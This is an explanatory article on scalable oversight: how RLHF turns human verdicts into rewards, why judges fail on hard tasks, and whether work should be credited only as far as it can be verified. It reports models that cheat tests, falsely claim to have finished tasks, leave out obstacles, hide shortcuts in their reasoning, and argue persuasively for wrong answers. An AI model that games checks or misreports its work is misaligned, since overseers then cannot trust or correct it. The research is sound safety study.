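# Overseeing and valuing AI work that people cannot judge

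## What does it mean that people cannot judge a task?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems at tasks where unaided human judgement is not reliable enough. Supervision here mostly means giving verdicts. Developers train AI systems on verdicts about which outputs are good, and customers and managers rely on similar verdicts when they decide what to pay for or act on. Whoever gives the verdict is the judge, usually a person and sometimes a weaker AI model standing in for one. It is easy to find a competent judge for a short summary or a birthday poem. Somebody also has to decide what a thousand changes to a large body of software are worth, or a proof that no mathematician has read to the end, and competent judges for such work are much harder to find.

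### How a human score becomes a training reward

The standard way to train a language model on human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Liu, Shi and Sun's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers first fine-tune a model on good answers that people wrote. They then show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, since comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model saves money by standing in for people, whom developers then need to ask less often (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

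The reward model usually rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the unobserved quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Developers pick the scores that make the choices they observed most probable. Because the chances depend only on differences between scores, adding five points to every score changes nothing. The reward model can therefore rank answers but cannot measure their absolute worth.

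Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. When someone asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. Such a comparison works if the person knows who the president is or can look it up. If the people comparing the answers had no idea and guessed, they would split evenly, and the fitted difference between the true and false answers would be zero. If 73% of them wrongly remembered Zuma, the false answer would get a one-point lead, and asking more people who misremembered at the same rate would only make the estimate of that lead more precise.

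The last stage of training passes the error on. Developers maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the two drift apart. The penalty is needed because a model that optimises hard against an imperfect reward model tends to exploit its weaknesses. At the optimum, the odds of one answer over another are the original odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\tau}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. With $\tau = 0.5$, a one-point lead for the wrong answer makes it about seven times likelier relative to the right one. With no lead either way, the odds stay where they were. The reward therefore carries no information about distinctions that the judges could not draw.

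A model might still generalise from tasks that people score well to tasks that they score badly. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports experiments at OpenAI in which a small model supervised a larger one. The larger model outperformed its supervisor by a fair margin on a range of language tasks, but hardly did so on reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. Leike treats this only as an analogy, since people differ from small models. The result still fits a prediction that Leike (2023) made in an earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that RLHF should start to fail when AI attempts tasks too difficult for people to evaluate reliably. Leike reasoned that the difficulty of the tasks AI can attempt keeps rising, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not. Evidence that people do give wrong scores has accumulated since.

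### Four reasons a judge fails

People may be unable to judge a task for several different reasons. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent that acts faster than a person can review from one that works outside the reviewer's expertise. People may also be unable to judge a task because they have not agreed on what a good answer is, or because no human can follow the argument. These differences matter because a fix for one problem may do nothing for another.

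**Checking takes too long.** Software review is the obvious example. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that in the second quarter of that year its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. A competent engineer could understand any one of those changes in an afternoon, but there isn't enough time to review them all this way. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if it cannot keep pace. More reviewers would help, as would reviewing a sample or giving each reviewer an assistant that points to suspicious lines.

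**The judge lacks expertise.** The usual solution is to find someone who knows more. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) deals with the case where no single specialist knows enough. For example, an AI system might pick a diagnosis from a list for a patient whose symptoms could belong to cardiology, oncology or some other specialism. A cardiologist may not be able to name the disease, but can often say that it is not a heart disease. The paper's method sends each question to a randomly chosen specialist, who answers only whether the option in their own field is correct.

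When a specialist can only rule out one wrong option, each veto is weak evidence, but many vetoes together are enough to estimate how accurate the system is. With four options, the specialist vetoes one of the three wrong ones, so a correct answer always survives and a wrong answer survives two times in three. If $q$ is the share of answers that survive, accuracy is $3q-2$, so a system whose answers survive 90% of vetoes is right 70% of the time. At that accuracy, an estimate from vetoes needs nearly four times as many labels as one from full answers to be equally precise. The method also needs a list of options that contains the right answer and a specialist for every option, and a treatment plan written in free prose has neither.

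**No agreed standard exists.** Leike's example is judging which of two replies is less offensive. Two judges with plenty of time and every relevant qualification may still disagree. By the arithmetic above, if half the judges firmly prefer one reply and half firmly prefer the other, a single reward model fits a difference of zero, just as it would if they were all guessing. Hiring more judges measures the disagreement better but does not settle it. Somebody has to choose a standard, or choose whose judgement counts. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, suggests writing a rubric for such work, training against it, and revising it until it is hard to game.

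**No human can follow the argument.** On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) notes that no human has read it through. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and that every step was valid. The proof is correct, but McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

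It is hard to say how far this proof is beyond people and how far it is just very long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the version in ordinary language runs to about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge bets that most of it is unnecessary. At twenty pages per working day, a reader would need some twelve years. A clearer case of a proof beyond people would be one that stays opaque however long one spends on it, because it relies on concepts foreign to human thought or on patterns that an AI system picked up from huge amounts of data. A mechanical check can replace the human reader if one exists. Otherwise, somebody has to turn the argument into one that people can follow, or the judge has to rule on only part of it.

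### Finding an answer and checking one

Much of the hope for overseeing strong AI systems comes from the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Leike's 2023 talk gives the example of a bug. People are slow and not very good at searching a large program for bugs, but if an assistant names the line and an input that makes the program misbehave, they can confirm the bug in minutes. Similarly, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to verify but very hard to find.

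Judging a task is sometimes harder than doing it. For example, writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a given signature is genuine. The bug example also has a limit, which matters more in practice. A judge can quickly confirm a bug that somebody has pointed out, but confirming that no bugs remain can be as hard as the original search. Checking ten reported bugs therefore doesn't show that the program has no others.

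Machine checking and human checking also establish different things. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the ones before, even over millions of lines. It cannot confirm that the formal statement says what its author meant. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a group of AI agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. A person still has to compare the statement with the intended claim. Most work, such as a legal strategy or a research plan, has no checker of this kind.

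### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and flawed judgement

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the most careful definition of the kind of task where these difficulties are worst. It starts from a distinction that Leike drew in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* (November 2024). A crisp task has clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree. Writing the code for an experiment is an example. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ about whether an output is good.

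People can judge some fuzzy tasks well. They easily recognise a picture of a bus, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues therefore single out hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which are "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Systematic flaws matter because averaging many judgements tends to cancel out random mistakes but not mistakes in a common direction. Training makes the problem worse because it leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss.

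The main example is deciding whether a new AI system is safe. Researchers cannot release it where it could do serious harm and see what happens, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and must judge how much they can learn about safety from the results. They must also combine many results, which can look like stronger evidence than they are. Ten papers that each suggest a system is safe provide little more evidence than one if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

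These categories do not correspond neatly to the four reasons for failure. The Riemann proof is an extremely crisp task, yet nobody has read it. Judging which reply is less offensive is a fuzzy task, but where people merely differ in taste there may be no systematic flaw. Crisp work can also have fuzzy parts. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another. Somebody or something has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript, even though the work looks like engineering.

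### Too much work, or work beyond understanding?

Researchers have defined scalable oversight in two ways, which tend to lead to different research. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making effective use of limited amounts of human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) instead defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The second definition suggests that more human oversight may not be enough, because people may lack the skills to judge the work.

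Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that quantity is the more central problem. Shlegeris considers AI systems that take a great many actions, any one of which people could understand if they spent long enough on it. Because they cannot spend that long on each, a developer has to set a budget of human labour per action, which will be a tiny fraction of the whole project's cost. An action can therefore be far too subtle to judge within that budget but still well within human understanding. Shlegeris grants that people might be unable to understand some conceivable actions even with a project's entire budget, and that the distinction makes no difference for those. But Shlegeris thinks much of the danger comes from early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people, and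 such actions seem implausible for them.

This changes what is worth studying. If large models learn a lot from each example, developers might do best to buy a few very expensive verdicts instead of the many cheap ones they buy now. It also becomes useful to know whether oversight fails because it yields too few verdicts for the money or because the verdicts arrive too late, for instance when an agent has to wait for permission to act.

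Later evidence fits the argument well. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the economy as a race between the cost of automating work, which is falling rapidly, and the cost of verifying it, which stays high because verification takes human time. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They examined public software projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose 183%, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use and to 46% on the rest. The code and comment figures come from different samples, but together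 they suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

The argument for the other reading is that people would still fail to judge some tasks even with unlimited time. Leike wrote in January 2026 that people can still read and understand what current models produce, and that many safety methods depend on this. Once that stops being true, he wrote, improving a model would feel like trying to raise a score "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He also reported that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025.

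The two readings differ in whether a judge's verdict gets closer to the truth as the judge spends longer on it. For a change to a program, it generally does. Bowkis and colleagues describe a case where it did not. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They had decades and plenty of expertise, but it took Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and then Einstein's theory in 1905 to change their minds. Nobody can safely run the corresponding experiment on a dangerous AI system. Shlegeris's description fits most of the work that AI systems do today, including most of their code, but it does not cover judgements about what a body of evidence means, because spending longer on those may only make a judge more confident in a mistake.

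### Proposals for helping the judge

Amplification means answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, having AI assistants answer those, and combining the answers. The judge then needs to check only the small pieces and how they fit together.

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the judge assesses the arguments and does not have to work through the task itself.

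Market schemes set up a market for the judge's verdict or for the information behind it. In market making, one model predicts the judge's final verdict and another earns reward for arguments that change the prediction. In an information market, sellers offer information to a buyer, who must decide what it is worth.

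## What happens when people score work they cannot judge?

A judge who cannot assess a piece of work often has to score it anyway. One can write the score as

$$S = Q + E$$

where $Q$ is the true quality of the work and $E$ is the judge's error. Errors that are as often too high as too low may look harmless, since they leave the average score unchanged. But developers do not train on the average. They reward the outputs that score highest, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrated it.

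Suppose a judge scores nine answers to the same question. Three have a true quality of 50, three of 60 and three of 70. At each level, the judge underrates one answer by 25 points, scores one correctly and overrates one by 25.

| True quality | Score if underrated | Score if correct | Score if overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 60 | 35 | 60 | 85 |
| 70 | 45 | 70 | 95 |

The three overrated answers have the highest scores, 95, 85 and 75. Picking them raises the average score from 60 to 85, but their average quality is 60, the same as for all nine answers. If the errors had been 4 points instead of 25, the top three would have been the three best answers. How much the errors harm the selection depends on how large they are compared with the differences in quality.

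The same holds for larger pools. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with variances $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, and the errors average zero, then the expected quality of an output with score $S$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,(S-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality. When the two variances are equal, half of a high scorer's lead over the average is error. Consider the top scorer out of 100 outputs, with quality measured in standard deviations above the average. A perfect judge's winner would be at about 2.5. If a judge's errors vary three times as much as quality does, the winner will be at about 0.8.

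Adding judges reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose that eight-ninths of the error variance in this example is specific to each judge and one-ninth comes from a misconception they all share. Averaging eight judges' scores then raises the winner's quality to 1.4, but no number of judges can raise it above 1.8. RLHF makes high-scoring outputs more likely rather than keeping only the top one, and the reward model learns whatever errors the judges share.

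### Why the remaining mistakes are hard to see

Training also changes which mistakes a model makes. Suppose a model makes 50 conspicuous mistakes, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. If training removes whatever they catch, 5 conspicuous mistakes and 45 subtle ones remain. The model now makes half as many mistakes, but reviewers catch only 18% of them, down from 50%. On a second pass they will find 9 mistakes where they found 50 before, and may conclude that the model has improved far more than it has. This can happen even if the model has no aim of deceiving people.

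Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be one of the main problems with handing safety research to AI agents. They add that agents may make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of a goal, might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. They also worry about agents that design their own measures of success, because a flaw in a measure carries over into all later work that optimises for it.

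People can still catch many of these mistakes. One way to count them is to give a model an impossible coding task, so that any success it reports must be false. Bowkis and colleagues quote two results from developers' reports on models released in the first half of 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that newer models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. These results do not show whether the 29% has gone up or down, because a model can fail to mention an obstacle without claiming to have finished.

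Training that penalises the signal reviewers rely on can make shortcuts harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reviewer who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought that the penalty was working. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

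### An experiment on training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure this effect on real reviewers. The researchers chose tasks with known answers and hid the answers from the reviewers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide whether it had chosen correctly. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Everyone saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

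The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people's verdicts on this kind of task and one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Setting | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
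|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, reviewers approved more outputs in every setting, but the outputs were correct hardly more often. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training), so they weren't approving more because they had become lazy. The question-answering model had become better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented statistics. The programs had become harder to read, and incorrect ones could now pass all of the three to five tests that a reviewer wrote.

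The experiment now looks much weaker as evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages off after a few hundred words. In about 86% of cases, the remaining text was not enough for the model to work out the answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they reran the original setup, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

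Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not rerun the human study. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

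The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wen and colleagues' reviewers did approve more wrong answers, but the model that wrote them had little chance of learning to be right. Training made the model more accurate when the reward model could compare its answers with the passage. Without that comparison, the reward contained almost no information about accuracy, so the model could improve its score only by changing how its arguments sounded. Few developers would deliberately hide the text from the reward model, but a model is in much the same position when its judge can read every page of a proof or a safety assessment and still not tell whether it is right.

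### Right answers marked wrong

A judge can also score an answer too low. In the table of nine answers, one answer of quality 70 came first with a score of 95, and another of the same quality came seventh with 45. Training would make answers like the second rarer, although nothing is wrong with them.

Even a carefully made answer key can mark a correct answer wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, who also supplied the answers. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The answers are numerical and hard to guess, so the researchers could grade them automatically. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. After the final runs, however, an automated analysis showed that two problems left a convention unspecified, so an answer could be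 right and still not match the expert's. The researchers changed the key to accept the conventions the models had used.

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a key is wrong on two of 50 problems. A weak model that solves 25 problems, including those two, would have 27 answers marked wrong, of which only two are right. A strong model that solves 49, including the same two, would have three answers marked wrong, of which two are right. Most of the strong model's apparent mistakes are errors in the key, and training on the key would teach the model to reproduce them.

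Physicists could settle these disagreements by redoing the calculation. But if an expert disagrees with an AI system about what a set of safety tests implies, there may be no calculation to redo. The expert then has no good way to tell whether the system made a mistake or the expert missed something. Rejecting every surprising conclusion would penalise the system when it is right, but an expert who accepted them all would no longer be judging its work.

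### Research that raises confidence

An obvious remedy is to give judges more time and let them look things up. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026; first released in July 2025) tested this on 106 freelancers. Each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. The researchers told them that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

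Participants got 74% of the answers right without the list and 73% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. They could have done as well by accepting every answer the model gave without doing any research. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less. Many participants treated finding no contradiction as confirmation. One wrote, about a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

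That reasoning is not foolish in itself. Suppose a judge starts out 75% confident, and that research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If the judge finds nothing, the proper confidence is

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 0.81$$

A judge may therefore be right to become more confident in a wrong answer, but average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall. It drops to zero in 30% of those cases and rises to 81% in the other 70%, for an average of 57%. In the experiment the average rose, so participants were reading too much into searches that had little chance of finding the problem. This result depends on few cases, because the model answered only 12 of the 48 questions wrongly. The list of research questions did not help much. For those 12 questions, domain experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a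 non-expert towards the right answer, which may be why.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. On the factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often gave their own answer when they already knew it and accepted the model's when they did not. The improvement may therefore not show that people learned to spot the model's mistakes by questioning it.

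People can get good results with a weak model by using their own answer when they know it and accepting the model's answer when they don't. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 75% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they will get 82.5% right, 7.5 points more than the model alone, without anyone examining the model's arguments. If the model improves to 95%, the person adds only 1.5 points. On questions the person cannot answer, their verdict is just the model's answer, so it cannot be used to correct the model.

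### Do judges know when they are out of their depth?

Deference would do less harm if judges knew when they could not assess an answer, because a developer could then ignore their scores or ask somebody else. Wen and colleagues' reviewers sometimes did know. When the trained model's programs fooled them, they mostly reported 75% confidence that the program was correct, perhaps because they knew how easy it is to miss a bug. On the reading questions, however, more of them approved wrong answers with 100% confidence after the model was trained than before.

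An alternative is to use the AI system's confidence to decide when to ask a person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 factual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off partly because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated. A range of other cut-offs also improved accuracy.

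They then tried giving people some of the AI rater's work. Showing its verdicts along with its reasoning or confidence made people do worse when the AI was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations from sources helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%. Once the raters had practised, though, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence reduced their accuracy.

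A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including whether a model was being deceptive and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. A majority of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so somebody who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time. The study tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for routing items to people or the model, picked in hindsight for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than from always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

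Routing did so poorly because confidence was a weak guide to who was right. One test is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 100% for a perfect guide and 50% for a useless one. The figure was 73% for Claude Sonnet's stated confidence, 68% for Gemini's, and only 64% for the amount of agreement among the three people. Routing by confidence also fails where a human check would be most valuable, because a wrong answer given with high confidence never reaches a person.

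Help from the models created a further problem. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds, one that offered three possible answers with reasons and one that split the task into parts and filled in most of them. Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the first kind and 64.5% with the second. But on items that Claude Sonnet had got wrong, people choosing among its suggestions were right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% when they worked alone. The fall was similar with Gemini and the second method. People also recognised fewer unsafe plans with help, 81.2% with the first kind and 84.9% with the second, compared with 89.7% without it. The researchers did not randomise these comparisons, so some of the difference may have other causes. An overseer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed that people were correcting fewer of the model's mistakes.

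### Asking specialists only what they can answer

Yin and colleagues propose another way to deal with the limits of expertise. Specialists can veto options in their own field and don't have to judge any others. Sometimes a specialist confirms an option instead, which supplies an ordinary correct label. The method combines vetoes and confirmations, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

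The difficulty is how little a veto tells us when there are many options. With $K$ options instead of four, the earlier formula for accuracy $A$, in terms of the share $q$ of answers that survive a veto, becomes

$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

Any error in $q$ is therefore multiplied by $K-1$. If mistaken vetoes lower the share of surviving answers by one point, the estimated accuracy falls by three points with four options and by fifteen points with sixteen. The method needs $1 + (K-2)/A$ vetoes to be as precise as one full label. A system that is right a fifth of the time on questions with sixteen options would need 71.

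Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked an AI system to assign each of a set of Japanese financial reports to one of sixteen industries. On 496 reports, its estimated accuracy was 10.8% using vetoes alone and 19.4% using full labels. Extending the set to 3,269 reports brought the estimates closer, to 26.6% with vetoes and 21.7% with full labels. On a larger medical set with fewer categories, the estimates were closer still, at 68.8% and 70.4%.

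The same vetoes can also be used to improve AI systems. Yin and colleagues fed veto-based scores to two programs that search automatically for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics problems and medical abstracts. In all of these experiments, however, the researchers generated the vetoes from known answers, so their simulated specialists never made a mistake or strayed outside their field. Real specialists will do both, and nobody will have an answer key to check how often. If the work also has no list of options to rule out, a judge who wants to stay within their competence may have to credit only the part they can check.

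## Should an output be worth only what people can verify?

A judge can divide an output into a verifiable part, whose correctness they can establish with the time, tools and help available, and the rest. The verifiable part has value $V$ and the rest has value $R$. Under the fallback rule, the judge credits the output with $V + R$ if they can assess the rest too, and with $V$ alone if they can't. The judge may still think the rest has value, but they withhold credit for it until somebody can check it.

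Suppose an output is worth 100 and judges credit only what they can verify. A judge who can verify 60% of it will credit it with 60, and one who can verify 30% will credit it with 30. "Value decay" is a convenient name for this fall in credit, though not an established term. Credit can fall even when the work is no worse, and a judge with better tools or more time could restore it.

A developer may use the credit as a reward in training, a customer may base a price on it, and whoever receives the work may use it to decide how far to act. The fallback rule can be right for one of these uses and wrong for another.

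### Deciding whether to use the work

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to improve its payment software. The agent fixes some bugs, and the company's engineers confirm the fixes with tests. It also redesigns how the software handles simultaneous payments, and nobody at the company can tell whether the redesign is sound. The fixes are worth 30,000 dollars. The redesign will bring in another 70,000 dollars if it is sound, but will cost the company 130,000 dollars in lost payments and repairs if it is flawed. Let $p$ be the probability that it is sound.

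If the company can install the fixes without the redesign, the output is worth

$$30 + \max(0,\; 70p - 130(1-p))$$

At $p = 0.9$ the redesign adds 50 on average, so the whole output is worth 80. At $p = 0.65$ the redesign adds nothing on average, so the output is worth 30. Below that, the company should leave the redesign out and keep the 30. The fallback rule leads to the right decision whenever $p$ is 0.65 or less. Above that it loses value, up to 70 if the redesign is certain to be sound.

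The fixes may instead depend on the redesign, so the company has to take both or neither. The expected value of installing everything is then $200p - 100$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.4$, a company that installed everything because it had verified fixes worth 30 would lose 20 on average. Crediting only the verifiable part is therefore cautious only when people can use that part without the rest, and often they can't. For example, a research plan with a correct budget is no use if its main experiment cannot answer the question.

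### Setting a price and a reward

It makes sense to treat $p$ as fixed when deciding whether to use the redesign, because the redesign already exists. Setting a price or reward is different because it affects the quality of the next redesign.

At $p = 0.9$ the company should install everything, but it doesn't have to pay for everything on delivery. It could pay 30 for the fixes now and promise a further sum if the redesign runs for a year without losing a payment. That promise would be worth almost its full amount to a supplier who knew the redesign was sound, and nothing to one who knew it was flawed. The company would then follow the fallback rule when deciding what to pay at first, but not when deciding what to use.

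A training reward needs more care, because the model adapts to whatever earns it. Suppose that the agent's developer adds a bonus $b$ for redesigns that look sound to reviewers who cannot judge them. If a model can make a redesign look better more easily than it can make it sound, training will favour looks. Say that $p$ starts at 0.9 and each point of bonus lowers it by half a percentage point. The expected value of installing everything becomes

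$$200(0.9 - 0.005b) - 100 = 80 - b$$

A bonus of 50 lowers $p$ to 0.65, which makes the redesign worth nothing on average. A bonus of 70, the full value of a sound redesign, lowers $p$ to 0.55. The output is then worth 10, less than the fixes alone, but a company that still believed in the old $p$ would install it expecting 80. The rate at which $p$ falls, half a percentage point per unit of bonus, is invented. The mechanism is the same as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the reward carried almost no information about accuracy and the model learned to argue better for wrong answers.

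The developer could give every redesign the same bonus, however it looked. That would remove the incentive to polish, but a flawed redesign would still get as much as a sound one. The fallback rule has the same weakness because it gives both nothing. It keeps the developer from training the model to make flawed redesigns look sound, but it doesn't train the model to produce sound ones. It also gives the model no reason to attempt a redesign, and steering effort away from redesigns can itself do harm.

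### The case for withholding credit

The argument for the rule is roughly that buyers who cannot tell sound work from flawed work must pay the same for both. Flawed work is cheaper to produce, so it drives out sound work. Buyers cannot avoid this problem by choosing a trustworthy supplier, because recognising one takes the expertise they lack. On this argument, work that nobody has verified adds no value that anyone can count on.

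The claim about prices comes from the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which models a market for used cars, some of them "lemons", American slang for bad cars. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both could gain from any sale. But only the owner knows the quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the better of these cars leave the market too, and the rest are worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price up to 2, the average quality on offer is half the price, so the cars are worth only three-quarters of the price to buyers and none are sold.

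The market for payment software could unravel in a similar way. Suppose that careful suppliers, whose redesigns are always sound, need at least 60 to cover their costs, and that careless suppliers, whose redesigns are always flawed, need much less. Buyers pay the expected value of a delivery, which is 60 or more as long as at least four-fifths of suppliers are careful. If a few more careless suppliers enter and the careful share falls below four-fifths, the price drops below 60 and the careful suppliers leave. Buyers who realise this will pay at most 30, for the fixes, and throw the redesign away.

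The fallback rule then describes the price sensible buyers end up paying. But Akerlof regards this outcome as a loss, because dishonesty drives out honest business as well as taking money from cheated buyers. In the car example, buyers and sellers together forgo an average gain of half a unit per car. The lemons argument therefore gives equally good reason to avoid paying one price for all unverified work and to look for something better than the fallback rule.

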